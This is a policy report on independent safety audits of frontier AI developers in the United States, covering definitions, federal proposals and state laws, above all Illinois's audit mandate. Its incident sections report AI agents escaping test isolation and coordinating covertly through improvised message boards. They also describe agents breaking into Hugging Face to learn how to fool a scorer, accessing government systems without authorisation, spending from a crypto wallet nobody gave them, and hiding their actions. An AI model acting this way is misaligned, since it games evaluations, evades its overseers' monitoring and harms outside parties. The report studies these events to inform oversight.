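# Third-party safety audits of AI systems in the United States: what regulators want and what auditors can establish

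## What a third-party safety audit is and who can require one

In a third-party safety audit of an AI system, a body outside the company that built the system compares the company's safety claims, practices or products with a stated standard. The standard may be a statute, the company's own published rules or what specialists regard as good practice. Outside auditors have long examined company accounts, and independent laboratories test food and electrical goods, but the practice is new for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and concluded that auditing of the leading AI companies, in the paper's rigorous sense, did not yet exist. A growing number of organizations did test AI models from outside.

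People also often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington. Bogen thinks this confusion leads people to expect results that a given exercise cannot deliver.

### Who does the checking

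In a first-party check, the developer's own staff test a model before release and write up the results. In a second-party check, a buyer or prospective buyer tests the system, as when a hospital tries out a diagnostic chatbot before signing a contract. In a third-party check, the examiner neither built the system nor is buying it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out in its report on third-party assessments that internal teams know their systems better than outsiders do. But those teams work for the company whose product they are judging. Outsiders can reduce that conflict of interest and bring expertise the company lacks, according to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

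An outside examiner is not necessarily independent. The Forum describes arrangements in which a developer brings in specialists because its own staff is too small or lacks expertise in a field such as biology. Those specialists add capacity to the developer's testing more than they test its claims, so their work is closer to a first-party check, regardless of who pays them. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who picks the systems to examine, who decides which questions the examiner may ask, and who decides whether the public sees the findings. A credible and reasonably disinterested examiner who confirms a company's statements falls in the middle of Bogen's scale. Examiners who choose their own questions and describe what they find in their own words are at the top.

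### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues offer the most careful definitions available, though several of the paper's 48 authors work at organizations that test AI models and so have some stake in a demanding definition of auditing. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organization running it. In this report, "evaluation" means only a test of what an AI system does or can do, such as giving a model 40 hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. "Verification" means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as the developer's figure for how much computing power it used in training. "Assessment" is a loose term for either or both.

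An audit is more formal than an evaluation, though it may well include evaluations. A qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance that the organization's statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. An evaluation can end with a number, such as 30 exercises solved out of 40, without establishing whether 30 is too many. An auditor needs a standard for deciding that, which is one reason Bogen urges evaluators to define the acceptable range of results before they run the test.

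Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify the leading AI companies' claims about safety and security and to evaluate their systems and practices against outside standards. The auditors would examine each company as a whole, including models that only its staff use, its protection against theft, and how its managers make safety decisions. They would also see confidential material, whereas most outside testers in late 2025 saw only what an ordinary customer sees.

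The Frontier Model Forum categorizes assessments differently. An assessor doing "confirmation" starts from the developer's own work and reruns its tests, reviews its methods or checks its argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Rerunning tests is worthwhile when, for example, a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous level of ability. An assessor doing "robustness" work uses different methods, including attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. Both kinds of assessment check the model and its protections. The Forum expressly excludes regulatory compliance, which is what the audit in the new Illinois law covers. A company and a legislator who both say they welcome third-party assessment may therefore mean quite different things.

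### The terms in the laws

State laws on the subject share a set of definitions, most of which come from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York and Illinois based their laws on the same template.

The California law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A model is general-purpose if its developer trained it on broad data and people can adapt it to many different tasks. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with their affiliates',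 exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by ability, because it bears more directly on risk than computing power does. Their definition covers any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. A developer that finds a way to train with less computing power may build a very capable model below the 10^26 threshold, which the California definition would not cover. But a fixed threshold gives a company certainty about whether the law applies, while the one-year standard depends on which tests are used and shifts whenever a competitor releases a better system.

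These laws are meant to prevent catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The risk can arise from developing or storing a model as well as from using it, so a model that never leaves the company's own computers can still pose such a risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists exclusions common to all three states: information already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

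This definition leaves out much of what worries the public. Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York laws with their own list of risks and found that the laws fully cover information security and partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour. The laws do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, so a developer could pass every audit under such a law without anyone having examined those harms.

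A safety framework, which statutes call a frontier AI framework, is the document in which a developer explains how it identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law requires the framework to set out the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk and the measures it then applies. The framework must also cover how the developer secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework. CSIS, a think tank, compared state and international regulation in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found similar documents in foreign rules.

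Most frameworks work in two stages. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer writes the thresholds. In Illinois, the developer must review the framework at least once a year and may change it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

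### Following the rules and having good ones

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed the law or its own framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the framework requires. Bogen lists the two as separate goals, and a company can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give each model a 100-question quiz about dangerous pathogens before release, and to hold the model back if it answers more than 90 correctly. A new model answers 85 correctly. The company files the result, publishes its report on time and releases the model. A compliance auditor inspects the records, confirms that staff ran the quiz and that the score was 85, and passes the company without criticism.

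An adequacy assessor first checks whether the quiz measures the danger. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology and miss the ability to build a weapon. If a model that scores 85 can also talk a novice through the laboratory work, the quiz is an inadequate safeguard, and the assessor fails the company even though it kept every promise it made. Conversely, a developer with excellent safeguards can pass the adequacy assessment but still break its framework, for example by running only two of the three rounds of attack testing it promised.

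Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system", confirming the claim teaches outsiders almost nothing. They therefore want auditors to measure companies against relevant standards, including informal good practice, as well as against the companies' own statements.

But few such standards exist. The Forum acknowledges that there are no agreed technical standards for testing dangerous abilities, and that this makes assessors' results hard to compare. Two competent compliance auditors should usually agree because they work from the same written text, while two adequacy assessors might disagree in good faith about how much risk is acceptable. A legislature that wants consistent verdicts next year has reason to choose compliance audits, even though they check a standard that the company partly wrote. The public may also misread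 the result. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what people think a clean audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to check, and the phrase "passed its safety audit" could lead people to make the same mistake.

### Who can demand an audit

Congress has the widest power, since it could require audits of every frontier developer in the country and override state laws on the subject. As of early December 2026, it has not overridden those laws, and no federal law in force requires a safety audit of a frontier model. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills, one of which would require outside audits, had reached the House floor. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all still proposals.

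Congress has been moving away from overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from June that would have suspended them for three years. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would displace a stronger state law.

Federal agencies can act within the sectors that Congress has given them, such as cars, medical devices and banking. When something they regulate uses AI, they can ask for evidence about that use. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A sector agency's authority is poorly suited to requiring that second audit, because a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector.

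States can regulate AI developers unless Congress stops them. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to add an independent audit requirement, which takes effect in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency must list any federal audit rules that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, and that the law sets up a process for developers to satisfy the state's rules by complying with the federal ones.

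Cities can require audits only if their states allow it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new Illinois law reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago could not impose its own audit rule.

The White House cannot by itself create a general legal duty to undergo audits, but it can ask companies to agree to them voluntarily. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31. A coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had already told Senate leaders in September that earlier voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

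### The government's own testers

The federal government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Unlike a private auditor, CAISI is not hired by the developer. Its testing is evaluation in this report's sense, meaning that it finds out what a model can do but does not certify that the company kept to its framework. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, revealed safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

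Proposals differ on whether government staff should do most of this work. Brundage and colleagues argue that they should not, because governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and because an oversight system run by one institution concentrates a great deal of power. They would have private auditors do the examining while public authorities set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. Two of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, similarly rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess developers under a government licence or registration. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast developers' models gain abilities, which would make CAISI, now a testing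 body, much more like a regulator.

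## Why lawmakers want outside auditors

### Early proposals, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models and safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He also wanted independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would judge whether a model met the standards. He reasoned that the danger would grow with the models' abilities, so the rules should apply only to models above a certain level.

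In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, but no one could enforce the promise. In October President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. The developers still did the testing themselves. The order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations inspired the one in later state bills, according to CSIS.

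The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked for something closer to what Illinois has since enacted. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024, which drew on more than 1,400 public comments, recommended that the government require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems, in some cases both before and after release. The report compared these evaluations to financial audits, which let investors trust accounts they cannot check themselves. The NTIA used "high-risk" to mean risky to people's rights or safety, so a program that screens job applicants could qualify. The frontier laws of 2025 and 2026 cover a much narrower set of dangers.

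The NTIA could only advise, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office in January 2025. According to CSIS, the new administration saw regulation mainly as an obstacle in a race with China. States also hesitated. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and New York's legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before it became law.

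### Mythos and the June directive

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and restricted access to it. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic disclosed this itself, so an auditor would have had no hidden defect to discover. The model's ability alarmed officials, as did how little they had in place to deal with it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe" (quoted by CSIS), but the order that followed in June was voluntary.

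Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the Mythos model's hacking abilities were the reason, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, provided for licensed private auditors, as does the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

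On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic had released to the public, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) traces the decision to another company, which had found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

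An auditor who tried to defeat Fable's safeguards might have found the same weakness first, though no tester can try everything. An audit would more reliably have given officials a written account of how well the safeguards worked to judge the new report against. Bullock and Sexton both want a regular process partly for this reason. Some supporters also see audits as a restraint on the government as well as the companies. Bullock objects that officials improvised with powers written for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process.

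### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were working on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have so that it could measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

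OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the isolated computers could reach. By May 26 an agent had used the store to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, but the people who later ran the security response did not grasp their significance. On June 27 responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to a message board the agents had improvised in Artifactory. The staff on call decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents overloaded Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by July 8. On July 11 they were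 running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16, it attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose, and it had already reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected, according to Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An OpenAI security alert on July 19 led staff to the agents' activity, and on July 20 they connected it with the break-in. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21. Hugging Face had therefore known about the attack for days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

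An audit of each model before its release would have missed this, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. An auditor of the whole company would have had a better chance. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor could have spotted the omission from a list of what OpenAI monitored, without finding any of the unknown software flaws that the agents exploited. But the auditor would have had to look at the right time, and OpenAI would have had to act on the advice. If OpenAI's safety framework did not require it to monitor internal tests, an auditor checking compliance with the framework would have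 had no grounds for complaint.

Outsiders had already described this kind of behaviour. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a report based on confidential information and internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. Outside assessors with good access could see the pattern, but they had no power to make a company act on it.

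After the attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents could already generate them.

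The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and its own response to the attack, and it could redact non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected judgment calls in drafting and editing. An auditor with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia responded by seeking to add language on containing models to the bill.

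### The incidents that came out later

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. An auditor who read OpenAI's internal records could probably have found the episode, since the company had already reviewed and classified it. It is less clear whether the auditor could have faulted OpenAI for not disclosing it, given the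 lack of a reporting standard.

OpenAI then began publishing cases on a dedicated page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one case from June, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on June 26, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it. OpenAI did not discover this until September.

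Another of OpenAI's agents entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June. OpenAI did not know for months and notified Australia 84 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to a government server. Both said they had no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

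These cases would have been harder to audit than the wiki episode. An auditor who reviewed OpenAI's incident log in July would have found no entry for the wallet or the Medicare service, because OpenAI did not know about them. The auditor would have had to search the agents' raw transcripts, or establish that no one at OpenAI was searching them. METR wants outsiders to have that kind of access after a serious incident, along with the right to run the models involved, interview staff and scan training data for similar behaviour.

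Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, disclosed between July 30 and September 9, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A fairly ordinary inspection might have caught the configuration error, because an auditor can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet before the test starts. But outside testers can make similar mistakes, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its July test of Mythos 5.

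### Does self-assessment leave a gap?

Brundage and colleagues make a general case for auditors. Developers gain from releasing models quickly, so outsiders have reason to doubt a developer's word that its model is safe. Outsiders cannot check for themselves, because much of the evidence is confidential. Publishing all of it would not solve the problem, because interpreting it takes specialists. Governments employ too few specialists, so the public needs private experts who can see confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

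There is good evidence that developers have a conflict of interest, but that conflict does not explain everything that went wrong in 2026. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. OpenAI's silence about the wiki is at least consistent with such motives. The June 27 decision and the unheeded observations in May look more like confusion, in which people who saw something odd did not grasp what it meant or did not tell those who needed to know. Once OpenAI understood the attack, it published an unflattering account and paused some of its training, by its own account at significant cost. Brundage and colleagues also warn of groupthink, in which coworkers come to share the same blind spots, and this can happen even at an honest company. An auditor can help with blind spots only by asking questions the company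 has not asked, so rerunning the company's own tests would not be enough.

Confidentiality limits what companies can disclose. Some models never leave the company, and details of how safeguards work could help people defeat them. But companies also withhold material that they could probably publish. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack left out the instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI also limited METR's public report to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The researchers who exposed the wiki episode rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Stricter disclosure laws would therefore narrow the information gap, but not close it, even without auditors.

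The Hugging Face investigation makes it easy to believe that the public could not interpret the evidence. METR and Redwood had more than 70,000 messages and files to read, along with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. This was too much for the investigators too, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Interpreting such evidence requires expertise, but even a few experts may not be able to do it well in a few days.

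The federal government has little capacity to evaluate AI systems itself. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million, though CAISI does have testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Congress could fix the shortage with money, so the shortage is as much a reason to expand CAISI as to use private auditors. Bullock argues for building federal expertise in any case, because the federal government would have to handle a serious emergency and could not assemble a competent staff in a few months. Money alone may not solve the hiring problem that Brundage and colleagues describe.

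The argument is weakest in its last step, which assumes that private auditors can fill the gap. An auditor is useful only if something makes it willing to give a client bad news. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the conflict of interest may move from the developer to the auditor. Bullock expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to give clients the least trouble, and Sexton warns of rubber stamps.

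Brundage and colleagues also make a commercial argument for audits. A hospital or bank that wants to use a frontier model cannot easily investigate the developer, and insurers have trouble pricing risks that no one has measured. With a shared audit, each customer would not have to investigate separately, and careful developers could prove that they are careful. Without one, a careless company can make the same claims for less money. These commercial benefits give people who care little about catastrophic risk a reason to want audits too.

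### The case against a mandate

Rigorous audits are expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate about a week of one incident, not counting anyone's time. Brundage and colleagues concede that some costs will always remain, and they argue for wide participation because optional audits would leave responsible companies bearing costs that their rivals avoid. The expense is easier to justify for the largest developers, which the state laws single out. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face attack, and an audit that prevented one such episode could pay for itself. No one yet knows how often audits would do so.

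Sexton acknowledges that developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. Sexton would therefore make any decision to block a model temporary and reversible, and would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use new models first. Sexton also points out that Anthropic faced a delay in June even though no process existed. An auditor who examined the whole company on a fixed schedule would not need to delay any release, but might not see a dangerous model until the public was already using it.

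The Trump administration's main worry is China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by calling for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation", and CSIS describes the administration's aim as winning the global AI race. American audits would slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors. They would also do nothing about dangerous models built elsewhere, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its agents soon. Supporters of audits have only a partial answer. Audits that cover security would make it harder for a foreign government to steal American models, and customers at home and abroad might prefer products that someone independent has checked. Neither point shows that the benefit would outweigh the delay, because that depends on how long the audits take.

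Every auditor with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues respond that companies already show sensitive material to accountants, prospective buyers and security testers, and that a few members of an audit team can inspect the most sensitive items on the company's premises. METR's staff worked this way at OpenAI's offices. The comparison with accountants is limited, since a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model indefinitely. But auditors can answer many useful questions, such as which tests the company monitors, without handling the weights.

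The most serious objection to audits is that they could give false reassurance, because better contracts and tighter deadlines would not fix that. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of confidence and judge the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They also warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. A weak standard makes the problem worse. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, satisfies California's law with a bare-bones framework. A company that kept such modest promises could easily pass a compliance audit. If customers and legislators relaxed as a result, they could be worse off than if they had stayed uncertain.

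Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how confident they are and what assumptions their findings rest on, and to let the findings expire when those assumptions no longer hold. That would help careful readers, but it would not close the expectations gap for a customer who learns only that the company passed. Auditors cannot show that a model is "proven safe," in Hassett's phrase, and until their methods improve, a narrow audit that confirms a few specific facts is easier to defend than a general verdict that a model is safe.

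### What OpenAI gains from a mandate

OpenAI now supports the kind of legal requirement that Altman described in 2023. On September 15, 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

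The timing suggests that OpenAI could benefit from an independent opinion. It had admitted its silence about the wiki ten days earlier, and in August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face attack, while other states had asked it to preserve documents. An independent opinion is more useful to a company in that position than to one whose word people still accept. Brundage and colleagues also list a legal advantage for developers: a good audit could serve as evidence of reasonable care if someone later sued. And a mandate would bind OpenAI's competitors, so they could not save time and money by skipping the checks.

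A sceptic might add that OpenAI can afford auditors more easily than a smaller rival can. That would matter most for companies just above whatever size threshold Congress chose, since those below it would be exempt.

How much an audit mandate would demand of OpenAI depends on who controls the audit. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose its outside investigators, set the dates they could examine and kept the right to redact their report. If a mandate left it with similar powers, the company would gain credibility and give up little. It would give up much more if a regulator chose the auditor or set the scope of the audit.

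## State laws that require or license audits

### Audit clauses that failed

Legislators in California and New York tried to require audits of frontier developers before Illinois did. California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers write a safety and security protocol before training a frontier model and build in a way to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party auditing. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047 would also have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. CSIS notes that the bill also placed legal obligations on the auditors.

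Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill would restrict every application of frontier AI in the same way and did not suit the pace of technological change. Neither objection was specific to audits. The bill also made developers liable for catastrophic harms, and its shutdown requirement was among its most controversial parts. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether an audit requirement could have become law on its own.

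New York's RAISE Act became law without its audit clause. An early version required large developers to undergo an audit much like the one Illinois later adopted. It met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the clause quietly disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025.

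In July 2025, California legislators amended SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, to require developers to hire an outside assessor, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. CSIS found the same disagreement over audits in other states. A Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they used outside assessors, while a Michigan bill would make outside assessment compulsory but is not close to passing.

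### California's disclosure law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* on September 29, 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose whether outsiders helped assess their models, but a developer that used no outsiders can say so and still comply.

Without an audit, the state has to learn about problems in other ways. According to an official summary of the law (Governor of California, 2025), developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who disclose serious dangers. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

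All of these depend on someone noticing a problem and coming forward. If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, the attorney general may never find out unless harm follows or an employee objects. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without required verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group advocates stricter rules, but the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the 2024 veto reached a similar view. It cited the tobacco industry, which misled the public even though evidence of harm was available, and concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient".

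### What the Illinois audit covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald reported that he said Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but had been unwilling to. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

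The NYU Stern Center calls this argument weak because the audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves time to prepare, and because the law requires only a modest audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. This answers the complaint about safety standards better than the one about auditors. An auditor can check a company against its own promises without an agreed definition of a safe model, but still has to know how to examine an AI developer, and few people have done that.

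Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of large frontier developers and defines them as California does, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. Computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes counts toward the total that makes a model a frontier model, so a company can cross the computing threshold by continuing to train an older model.

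From January 1, 2027, the Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 1, 2028, large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The auditor must write a report that includes:

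- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act;
- any material deviations from that section, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry out the requirements and given them enough power to do so;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
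- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

Section 10 contains most of the developer's safety duties. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in Section 15, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The auditor therefore does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident. But the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can check whether staff followed that process.

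The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, unless a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers need not report such deception if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured no one, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under this law only if the agents' conduct qualified as reportable deception, which lawyers could dispute.

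The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention running the models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that these are necessary too, but the developer would have some grounds to refuse.

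The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and why. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply, so the Act gives them no clear right to read the auditor's full text.

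A developer violates the Act if it fails to have the audit done or to follow its own framework, or if it makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's main civil penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. METR's investigation of a single incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, so a thorough audit of a whole company could cost more than the fine for skipping it. A developer would also have to weigh larger fines in later years and bad publicity.

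### One developer's audit year

Suppose a private company called Halden has trained a frontier model and earns $700 million a year. In January 2027 it pays its share of the state's costs in running the law and files its disclosure statement, naming everyone who owns 5% or more of the company.

On January 1, 2028, Halden publishes its framework, with two main promises. Before releasing a model, Halden will test it on 100 hacking exercises and add safeguards if it solves more than 60. Its security staff will also record and review what AI agents do on the company's own computers. In February, Halden hires an auditor.

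In March, Halden releases a model that has solved 52 exercises. Halden publishes a report with the model that summarises this result and notes that an outside team spent a week attacking the model. Every three months, Halden also sends the state a summary of its risk assessments of models that its staff use internally.

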